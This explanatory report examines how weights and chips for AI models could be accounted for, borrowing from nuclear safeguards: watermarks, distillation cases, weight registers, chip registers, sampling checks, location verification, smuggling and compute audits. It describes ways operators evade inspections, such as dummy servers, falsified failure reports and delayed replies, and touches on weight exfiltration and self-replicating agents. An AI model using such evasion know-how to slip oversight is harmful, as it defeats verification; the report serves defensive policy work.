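Investigators may have only the text that a suspect model writes. Many text watermarks are added by the software that picks each next word, so a thief can avoid them by running the model with different software. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) puts the watermark into the weights instead. It works on "mixture of experts" models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each fragment of text. Marking only selected experts limits the damage to quality. Since the choice of experts follows fixed rules, the developer can work out from a suspect text where the marked experts would have been active and test for the watermark.

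This cleverly avoids the need for access to the thief's servers, but it works only if the thief publishes some text or sells access to the model. An intelligence service that used a stolen model only for its own work would give the developer nothing to test.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student has its own weights and can differ from the teacher in size and design. No weight file leaves the teacher's servers, so distillation is neither theft nor diversion of weights. A register would correctly show every copy of the teacher's weights in place.

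Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is the best-documented way that abilities have leaked from American developers. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy customer. Google cited a smaller case of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

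The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his memo. A Lawfare article called the promised response, which included sharing information with companies, underwhelming. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists the six companies named in the advisory and reports its allegation that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3. Moonshot claims that K3, released in July, is on a par with Fable 5, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research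 Details Distillation for Military Use*.

It is harder to say how much of the Chinese companies' progress this explains. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and American developers have an interest in that explanation. If each of the 16 million answers ran to 1,000 tokens (word fragments), they would total 16 billion tokens, while large models typically train on trillions. The answers could not have replaced that basic training, so a company that distils still needs a lot of chips. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal in the later stages, when models learn to reason and use tools.

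The agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Forbidden distillation differs in who queries the model and under what terms, and the evidence for that is in customer accounts, payment records and patterns of queries.

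### Weights that anyone can download

Many developers, especially Chinese companies, publish their weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think this is narrowing the gap between China and the United States. Once thousands of people have downloaded a file, nobody can list the copies or recall them. Users can still check a fingerprint to confirm that a download is genuine, and police can use one to identify the model on a suspect's computer.

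Under INFCIRC/153, IAEA safeguards on nuclear material end when it has been consumed, diluted until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or made practically irrecoverable. The European Union's code of practice for AI likewise releases developers from its security commitments once they have securely deleted a model or published it. Deletion resembles the nuclear rule, but publication ends the controls just when the model becomes available to everyone. Lifting controls on a published model is sensible, because there is nothing left to guard, but it means that a regime for weights can only cover models whose holders want to keep them secret.

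### What a register can do

The same European code contains the closest existing rule to material accounting for weights. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, asks for "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". Developers should keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's weights. They should also set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and keep the keys in dedicated security chips.

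The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and neither Meta nor any of the large Chinese developers is listed. The registry is equivalent to a nuclear operator's own books. The code calls for regular independent security reviews where appropriate, but no inspector routinely checks the registry against the servers, as the IAEA checks a state's declarations against its nuclear material.

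Even an honestly kept registry cannot reveal a stolen copy, but it does list the places the developer has to defend. It also makes any copy on an unlisted server a breach of the rules, so staff can act on it without proving bad intent. RAND, an American research institute, recommended in 2024 that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to them, both of which require knowing where the copies are.

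The registry is more useful if the developer also records every time a machine reads the file, because reads, unlike copies, should balance against declared uses. If storage servers log 401 complete reads of a model in a month, and the company's systems loaded it 400 times for declared work, one read is unexplained. This is a kind of material balance that counts events instead of kilograms, and it has no measurement error.

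Its weakness is that it relies on the logs. A hacker with full control of a server may be able to alter them, and a developer diverting its own model could falsify them because it writes them. Someone could also copy the weights from the chips' memory while the model is running, without reading the stored file again. Equipment outside the operator's control could monitor for weights leaving, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to check a model's answers for hidden weight data.

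Confirming deletion is harder than confirming possession. An inspector can watch staff destroy a drive. Researchers have also devised tests in which a device must fill its entire memory with random data from the inspector and then return it, which shows that it has no room for anything else. Either method proves only that one device no longer holds the model. Inspectors who watch a state blend down 8 kg of weapons uranium know that the world has 8 kg less of it, but those who watch a company delete a copy of a model don't know how many other copies exist, and the company still has the model if even one remains. An agreement to destroy a dangerous model would depend far more on the holder's good faith, interviews and whistleblowers than on anything inspectors could measure.

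### Keys and numbered documents

Governments have long kept accounts of secrets that people can copy. The US armed forces do this for cryptographic keys, which let the holder read encrypted messages. Keys on paper or tape have serial numbers, and appointed custodians sign a receipt for each transfer. The custodians take regular inventories, and two people must be present at every stage of handling the most sensitive keys, including destruction. Each copy of a Top Secret paper traditionally had its own number too, and a control officer recorded everyone who had read it.

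These systems have failed in the way the conservation argument implies. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, and the men he recruited sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. They photographed the lists and put them back, so the inventories balanced. For part of that time, Walker was the custodian of his ship's keys. The FBI caught him because his former wife reported him.

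RAND has faced this problem itself. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, who worked there, took the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War home from his office safe in batches, photocopied it and returned it. When *The New York Times* began publishing it in June 1971, RAND's set had been back in place for well over a year, so an inventory would have found nothing missing. The access records were more useful. Few people had ever held the study, and suspicion fell on Ellsberg within days.

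Registers of this kind mostly help after a leak, by cutting the number of suspects. They may also deter insiders who know their names are on the list. Developers could strengthen this effect by giving each authorised copy of a model a slightly different watermark. Unlike a fingerprint, the watermark would act as a serial number, showing which site a leaked copy came from.

Cryptographic keys, unlike model weights, expire. The military replaces its keys often, so a stolen key reveals only the messages enciphered with it, and custodians who suspect a compromise can issue new keys at once. A stolen model cannot be cancelled, so it makes sense to apply strict accounting to the keys that encrypt the weights. These keys are tiny, few people need them, and a security chip can hold a key without ever releasing it, so the chip can be counted. Changing the key does not help, however, once a thief has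 the decrypted weights.

### How well developers guard weights now

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the five security levels that the field uses. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and most insiders. Level 5 is meant to counter the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report singles out weights because they embody the compute, data and algorithmic work that went into a model, a reason quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). In some cases, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

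Most frontier developers have since adopted some policy on weight security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies and lists weight security as a common element. The promises differ in strength. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examined earlier versions and found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights against states, but found no credible plan for doing so. Google DeepMind's planning stopped at level 4.

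*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 today. This is an outsider's estimate, and companies have good reason not to publish the details that would confirm or refute it. The known incidents are consistent with it. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) describes how a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The company told its employees and board but not the public, which learned of the breach from press reports the following year. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. He had copied hundreds of files to a personal account over about a year. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview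 model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

None of these people is known to have taken a weight file. The hacker read messages, Ding copied designs, and the group in April used a model that stayed on its owner's servers. But the absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that there have been none, because a stocktake can't reveal that a file was copied and a competent thief would not announce the theft.

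The most detailed plan for doing better is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from several laboratories. It aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft is meant to defend against a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and it borrows heavily from the rules for classified information. Weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that each occupy a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Staff would need the highest of five internal clearances to enter unescorted, and would work in pairs. Critical operations on the weights would need two people's approval.

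One of the draft's rules would make accounting easier, although that is not its purpose. Any transfer too large for an enclave's restricted connection has to travel on encrypted physical media. A drive in a sealed case has a serial number, and the sender and receiver can each sign for it, as nuclear plants do when they ship plutonium. But according to the draft, the rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

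Current chips are another obstacle. Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and the makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. That exclusion matters most for diversion, because a government that wanted to extract weights from a sealed machine in its own territory would have plenty of time to open it. The draft's main case for level 5 is a company nearly able to automate its own AI research. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, so companies could need level 5 protection before it is available.

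### Accounting for something else

If weights are so hard to count, inspectors might do better to track something else. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on nuclear regulation, argues that neither weights nor test scores are the right unit. It would track an AI system's verifiable identity, its "capability state" (what memory and tools it has, and whether it can replicate itself) and its lineage. Four kinds of event change the record: someone creates an agent, one agent splits into two, two merge into one, or an agent ends. For the number of agents, the balance would be

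agents at the end = agents at the start + creations + splits − mergers − endings

An inspector would investigate any difference between this total and the number found. Confidence in the record would fall whenever logging failed and recover after an independent check.

The proposal addresses a real gap, because the same weights can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous in an agent with access to a bank's systems, and a register of files treats the two alike. It could work well inside a company, where every agent needs credentials to do anything and the network can count them. But the essay bases nuclear accounting on "conserved quantities", and an agent's identity and lineage are no more conserved than a file is. The equation would catch an agent that an employee forgot to register, but it would miss a stolen copy running on someone else's servers, because that undeclared split would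 not change the company's count.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors locate the chips first and then check what each large site was doing with them. For weights, the approach they consider most promising is to keep the file inside one or a few data centres with strong security and to monitor those sites closely. The other party to an agreement would have to be able to verify that security, since the holder might be the one moving the weights out. Inspectors would then need to establish whether the weights had left those sites rather than how many copies exist, which nobody can determine.

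Chips do satisfy the first premise of the conservation argument, because a stolen chip is missing from its rack. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares them to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, since both do the processing. Every model needs chips to run, so counting someone's chips gives an upper limit on how many copies of a stolen model they could use at once. Counting chips helps much less against the first copy, which may need only one or two servers, because an inspectorate is unlikely to track computers in such small numbers.

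## Counting AI chips

A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 1,000 of the example chips described earlier about a year. Inspectors can find, identify and count those chips, which they cannot do with copies of a model. A data centre can therefore account for its chips one by one, as a reactor operator does for fuel assemblies.

A chip can be in only one place at a time. Makers give each one a serial number, and Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also contain a unique secret cryptographic key. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so their owners already keep lists of them. Above all, few companies can make them. Nvidia sells the most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of the leading designs, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the stacked memory they need.

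Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. A list of large data centres would miss a training run spread over many small ones.

### From factory to scrapyard

A chip balance for a data centre has the same form as a plutonium balance:

chips that should be there = chips at the last count + arrivals − transfers out − chips scrapped

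Suppose a site starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000, sends 3,000 elsewhere and scraps 2,000. It should have 107,000. If inspectors can find only 106,000, they have 1,000 chips to trace and cannot attribute the gap to measurement error. The reliability of the balance depends on the entries made at each stage of a chip's life.

**Production.** Some of the processors on each silicon wafer are defective, and the count can begin only after testing has identified them. A maker could therefore hide good chips by recording them as defective, much as a plutonium plant can overstate its waste. If each wafer holds 60 large processors, 100,000 wafers hold 6 million, and overstating the defect rate by one percentage point would hide 60,000. Inspectors could compare chip output with memory deliveries, since each finished chip of a given design needs a fixed number of memory stacks. The maker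 would then have to hide the memory too, which would take another company's help.

**Sale.** The chip maker knows which serial numbers it shipped and to whom. But the buyer is often a server assembler, which sells to a distributor, which may sell to a reseller. For the accounts to balance, every firm in the chain has to report the serial numbers it received and passed on, so that a chip leaving one firm's books must appear in another's.

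The final buyer records each chip's address and rack in a register. Until then, the chip stays on the seller's account, which gives the seller a reason to press customers to register promptly.

**Transfer.** Both the sending and the receiving site report a move. If only one does, inspectors have a discrepancy to investigate.

An operator could easily remove working chips from the record by falsely reporting that they had failed. If 5 per cent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed in a year, an operator that claimed 6 per cent would have 1,000 working chips to use elsewhere. Operators should therefore keep failed chips until an inspector or the manufacturer has examined them.

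A chip leaves the register permanently only after an independent observer has watched its destruction and recorded its serial number. Most old chips have resale value, so many that owners report as retired will have been transferred to someone else.

Inspectors could add up the registers to calculate the most chips anyone could be hiding, which is total production minus the chips that are registered, in warehouses or scrapped. They could never calculate such a limit for model weights.

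### How many chips to check

Inspectors could not handle 100,000 chips one by one on every visit, so they would pick some at random from the operator's list and ask to see them. The reasoning is the same as for the cans of plutonium. If *d* of the *N* chips on the list are missing and the inspector checks *n*, the chance *b* of missing them all is about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. Solving for *n* gives the formula that the IAEA also uses:

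*n* = *N*(1 − *b*<sup>1/*d*</sup>)

For 100,000 chips and a 10 per cent chance of missing them all:

| Missing chips | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 230 |
| 100 | 2,280 |
| 10 | 20,600 |
| 1 | 90,000 |

The number of missing chips that inspectors need to detect depends on the size of the training run they want to catch. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a cheat would need about 9,500 of the example chips for a year, and two dozen checks would be enough. If the limit were 10<sup>25</sup>, a cheat would need about 950 chips, and inspectors would need about 240 checks. If the next generation of chips were also ten times as fast, a cheat would need about 95, and inspectors would need about 2,400 checks.

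Repeated sampling makes missing chips easier to detect. A single visit with 230 checks has a 21 per cent chance of revealing that 100 chips are missing. If the chips stay missing, twelve monthly visits, each with a fresh random sample, have a 94 per cent chance. Repeating a plutonium balance gives no such gain when the error comes from a badly calibrated instrument.

Spreading the loss over many sites does not help a cheat avoid detection either, although it could under the IAEA's old goals for each facility. If a country has 50 sites of 100,000 chips each and inspectors make 230 checks at every site, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether 1,000 are missing from one site or 20 from every site.

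These figures hold only if the operator does not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose and has no time to bring missing ones back. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, makes this point about a bill before the US Congress that refers only to "periodic" audits. The criticism is sound, because a fixed annual date would let a smuggler rent the chips back for a week.

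The formula also assumes that a check never fails. If inspectors mistook a dummy for a real chip half the time, they would need about 460 checks instead of 230 to detect that 1,000 chips were missing.

### What a check has to establish

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with illegally sending AI servers to China. They alleged that the defendants placed thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse for auditors to see and used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels. An auditor who only read the labels would have counted the dummies as real servers.

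An inspector needs to know that the chip is the one on the list, that it is physically there and that it works. To confirm its identity, the inspector can rely on a secret key inside the chip instead of the label. The maker records a matching public key at the factory. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. Because the number is new each time, a recorded reply from an earlier check will not pass.

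A correct signature does not show that the chip is in the room, because the server could pass the question on to a chip in another country. The inspector can rule this out by connecting directly to the server with its network cables unplugged.

The test of whether a chip works is a standard calculation with a known answer and a time limit. It would expose a broken chip left in place of a good one. It would also expose a cheap device loaded with a stolen key, which could sign the number but not do the calculation fast enough.

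If each check took ten minutes, 230 checks would take one inspector about a week, and 2,280 would take more than two months. Operators would also object to having servers unplugged during a training run. A sensible approach would be for software to query every chip and for inspectors to physically examine a random few to confirm that the software's results are genuine.

### Location checks

After an inspector has established where a chip was on one day, a remote check can verify its location again at any time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists the main approaches as satellite positioning built into the chip, signals sent from a tracking site to the chip and back, and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. Satellite signals are weak inside buildings, so most proposals rely on timing a signal.

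A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip's key is at most 750 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Around Singapore, that circle includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but none of mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. Servers in several places narrow the area further.

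Signals in real networks travel slower than light and take indirect routes, so location estimates are usually accurate only to within a few hundred kilometres. That is often enough to identify the country, but not for places near a border, such as Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from China.

Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location, for instance by leaving a small computer with the key in Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen. They think current chips need better protection against tampering before inspectors can rely on such checks. A location check also does not show who is using the chip or what it is computing, and a chip that fails to reply may have been smuggled, broken or switched off. If 2 per cent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site were offline for innocent reasons, inspectors would have 2,000 unresponsive chips to explain,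 twice the 1,000 that might matter.

### What the law and the chipmakers do now

No country yet has a register of this kind. The United States requires exporters of advanced AI chips to obtain a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). A licence covers what the buyer promises before the sale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that neither exporters nor the department had a reliable way of knowing who held the chips afterwards.

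The Chip Security Act is meant to fill that gap. New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, after the Justice Department charged people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose among on-site audits, legal declarations by the holder and location checks. Companies would have to report chips whose location they could not confirm and any signs of tampering.

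The bill has since become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Reuters) that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December 2026 and that a vote could follow that week.

The closest thing to a chip register is a clause in the committee's version that, as Rehman points out, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them. The Budget Office expects the whole scheme to need ten extra officials and $12 million by 2031. Ten people could not inspect many data centres, so in practice exporters would do most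 of the checking, even though the people under suspicion are their own customers.

A larger limitation is that the law would apply only to exports, so chips in American data centres would stay outside any register. That is reasonable for a law against smuggling, but China could hardly accept a treaty that counted its chips and not those of the United States.

Chipmakers disagree publicly about whether tracking is practical, and at least one may be more confident in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that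 they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed.

Nvidia's actions support Foster's account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres that can indicate which country they are in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the location feature as optional software that uses the chip's security functions. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its Tensor chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Both systems help honest owners keep track of their chips,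 but a smuggler would not install the software.

### Smuggling and unregistered chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), and the admission was against his company's interest, so it is good evidence that smuggling happens, though not of how much. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

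Huang's account of one customer shows how little a chipmaker can do after a sale. He said that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the chips it had already delivered stayed where they were. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert technology to China, which the company denies, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Under a chip balance, Megaspeed's refusal would have been a discrepancy for inspectors to pursue.

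In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those chips performed like the ones in the earlier example, 140,000 of them could do about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year. That is enough for about 15 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, and 10,000 chips would be enough for one.

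Some unrecorded chips may have crossed borders legally. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sales to any company with a Chinese parent need a licence, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for the previous 18 months, although Trump administration officials dispute that this gap existed.

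Chinese developers can also use American chips without importing them. In his opening statement, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that they were working remotely on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be. The defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, which would regulate customers rather than hardware.

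### Chips and plutonium as chokepoints

A common objection to an IAEA for AI is that no input to AI is as excludable as plutonium, meaning that suppliers can't as easily stop others from getting it. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nobody sells either on the open market. An AI developer needs data, methods, engineers and computing power. Data and methods can be copied, and engineers can change jobs. Only computing power consists of countable objects, but companies buy it by the million chips for ordinary business, and each year a developer needs less of it to reach the same ability. AI chips are also hard to define. A broad definition would put gamers' graphics cards on the register, and a narrow one would leave out hardware that a determined state could use instead.

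The objection is weaker at the point of production. Plutonium is made from ordinary uranium, which many countries can mine, so the chokepoints are the reactor and the reprocessing plant. North Korea has built both, but it has never made an advanced AI chip, and neither have most rich countries. Perhaps four companies can manufacture processors near the leading edge, and the most advanced of them depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In terms of who can produce them, AI chips are therefore more excludable than plutonium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats excludability as one of the features that make computing power a good target for regulation.

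Once sold, AI chips are harder to track than plutonium. Most separated plutonium sits in a few dozen guarded places, while millions of AI chips are already in data centres across the world, and nobody has a complete list of them. Starting a register now would require an opening inventory compiled from makers' sales records, customs data and owners' declarations. Suppose the makers' records showed 10 million chips, and the register and scrap records together accounted for 97 per cent of them. Many of the remaining 300,000 would be chips whose paperwork was lost or whose failure was never recorded, but inspectors could not tell these from chips in a hidden cluster.

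Time only partly solves this problem. If the world's installed computing power doubled every year, chips made before the register began would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But there would be nearly as many hidden chips as before, and they would be nearly as fast. Whether they still mattered would depend on how much computing power a dangerous model needed by then, and that amount has been falling. A register started in 2026 would therefore do more to rule out a large secret programme at the frontier than a small one some way behind it.

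Huawei's AI chips would not appear in the records of Nvidia or TSMC. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, most or all for Chinese customers. Chinese production seriously weakens export controls, because a ban on American chips achieves less as China makes more of its own. It matters less for a treaty, because the IAEA does not depend on denying states nuclear material, and many countries under its safeguards run their own reactors and enrichment plants. If China agreed to a balance, inspectors could start it at a small number of Chinese factories, as they would in Taiwan.

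They would then have to rely on the keys inside the chips, and neither side has much reason to trust the other's keys. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. American officials would presumably be as suspicious of a key installed by Huawei, since a manufacturer that kept a copy could use it to sign for a chip that was no longer there.

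## Accounting for what the chips were used for

An inspector who has found all 100,000 chips at a site still does not know what the operator did with them. The operator may have used them all year to answer customers' questions, or may have spent part of the year training a model that an agreement forbids. To find out, inspectors would need a balance for computing as well as one for chips.

### Unaccounted compute

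Unaccounted compute is what remains after inspectors subtract the work an operator can explain from the work its chips could have done:

unaccounted compute = operations the chips could have performed − operations the declared work explains

Suppose each of the 100,000 chips can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the site could perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year. A 1 per cent error in the balance would be 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, three times the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. At a site with ten times as many chips, the same percentage error would hide ten times as many operations, just as it would hide ten times as much material at a plant handling ten times as much bulk plutonium.

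Chips rarely reach their peak rate, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that utilisation, the share of the peak that a chip achieves, ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, and that about 50 per cent is common in training. At a third of the peak, as in the earlier examples, the site would perform about 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year. One per cent of that is 10<sup>25</sup>, which is the European threshold. If the standard deviation were 1 per cent, then under the alarm rule for MUF a hidden run would have to reach 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

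Correcting for utilisation shrinks the margin of error but makes the balance harder to calculate. Without the correction, an honest operator whose chips performed 10<sup>27</sup> of a possible 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> unaccounted for, enough for 200 runs at the European threshold. To correct for it, inspectors would have to estimate what the chips could have achieved on that work, and each percentage point of error in utilisation would put the balance off by 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Data centres have no equivalent of the IAEA's benchmark for reprocessing plants, so 1 per cent is only an illustration and may be optimistic.

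Counting time instead of operations avoids part of the problem. The site has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a third of the peak rate takes about 8.3 million chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a registry of their chips' activities. Inspectors would verify the entries, and the operator would then have to show that too few unverified chip-hours were left for a forbidden run. Chip-hours are easy to count because a meter on each server's power supply shows when it was running, but it is much harder to establish what the chips did in each hour.

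Inspectors could divide the declared operations by the rate an efficient operator would achieve to find how many chip-hours the declared work explains. But if they assume 50 per cent utilisation and an honest operator manages only a third, about 290 million of its chip-hours are unexplained. If they assume a third, an operator that secretly reaches 50 per cent can finish its declared work in two-thirds of the year and use the remaining time for about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> hidden operations. Baker and colleagues favour assuming a high rate and helping slower operators to reach it, though they accept that this means handing over technology.

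Even the number of operations in a declared run is ambiguous. Chips often recompute a result because that is quicker than fetching it from memory. If this adds 50% more operations, a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in total. An agreement would have to specify whether repeated operations count.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can check declared work by having some of it rerun. The operator records the code, data, starting point and result of each piece of work, and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of every record. The inspectors then pick records at random, and a data centre that both sides trust reruns the work and compares its results with the recorded ones. The fingerprints commit the operator to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will pick, so it cannot correct only those.

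A computer can repeat a calculation exactly if it starts from the same point, whereas two analyses of the same plutonium solution give slightly different answers. According to *SciCheck* (2026), two training runs that begin from different random weights end with different and equally valid models, so inspectors cannot retrain a model from scratch and expect a match. If they instead rerun a short stretch of training from a saved state, with the same data in the same order, the results should agree almost exactly.

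The remaining differences come mostly from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Engineers can prevent these differences by keeping the order fixed or by using whole numbers, which need no rounding when added. Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini models on equipment that gave the same result every time.

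In November 2026, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presented a working prototype of the method and tested it on outsourced fine-tuning, where a client wants proof that the company it paid did the job. The prototype reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit across models of 7 to 14 billion weights. In a complete trial on a 7-billion-weight model, a random audit caught a false report of how much a step had changed the weights. Targeted checks also caught steps that the company had skipped.

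If the company had falsified one step in a run of 200, checking ten random steps would catch it only 5 per cent of the time. With ten false steps, the chance would rise to 41 per cent. The researchers tried to improve the odds by checking mainly the steps with unusual readings. This cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests where the cheat had altered the size of the training steps. In a third test, the skipped steps looked ordinary, and the audit took 38 per cent longer than plain random sampling. The researchers also knew what kind of cheating to look for when they set the number of checks, which real inspectors would not.

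Random sampling scales much better than measurement does. In the table, the operator has invented records for the chip time used by a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

| Chips at the site | Operations in a year | Share taken by the hidden run | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding it | Hidden run detectable if the balance has a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10% | about 30 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
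| 100,000 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 1% | about 300 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Inspectors can always run more checks at a larger computing site, but no measurement available at a reprocessing plant is precise enough to detect 8 kg of plutonium missing from 8 tonnes.

However, recomputation confirms only a job's result, not how long the job took. Suppose an operator declares that a job took 100 hours when it took 95. The rerun still matches because the result is genuine, and the operator has gained five hours of undeclared computing time. Over a year, hiding 5 per cent of the computing time at the 100,000-chip site would allow 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> undeclared operations. Inspectors can time the rerun on the same type of chip, but the operator may have given them slower code than it used. As with plutonium, the error grows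 with throughput.

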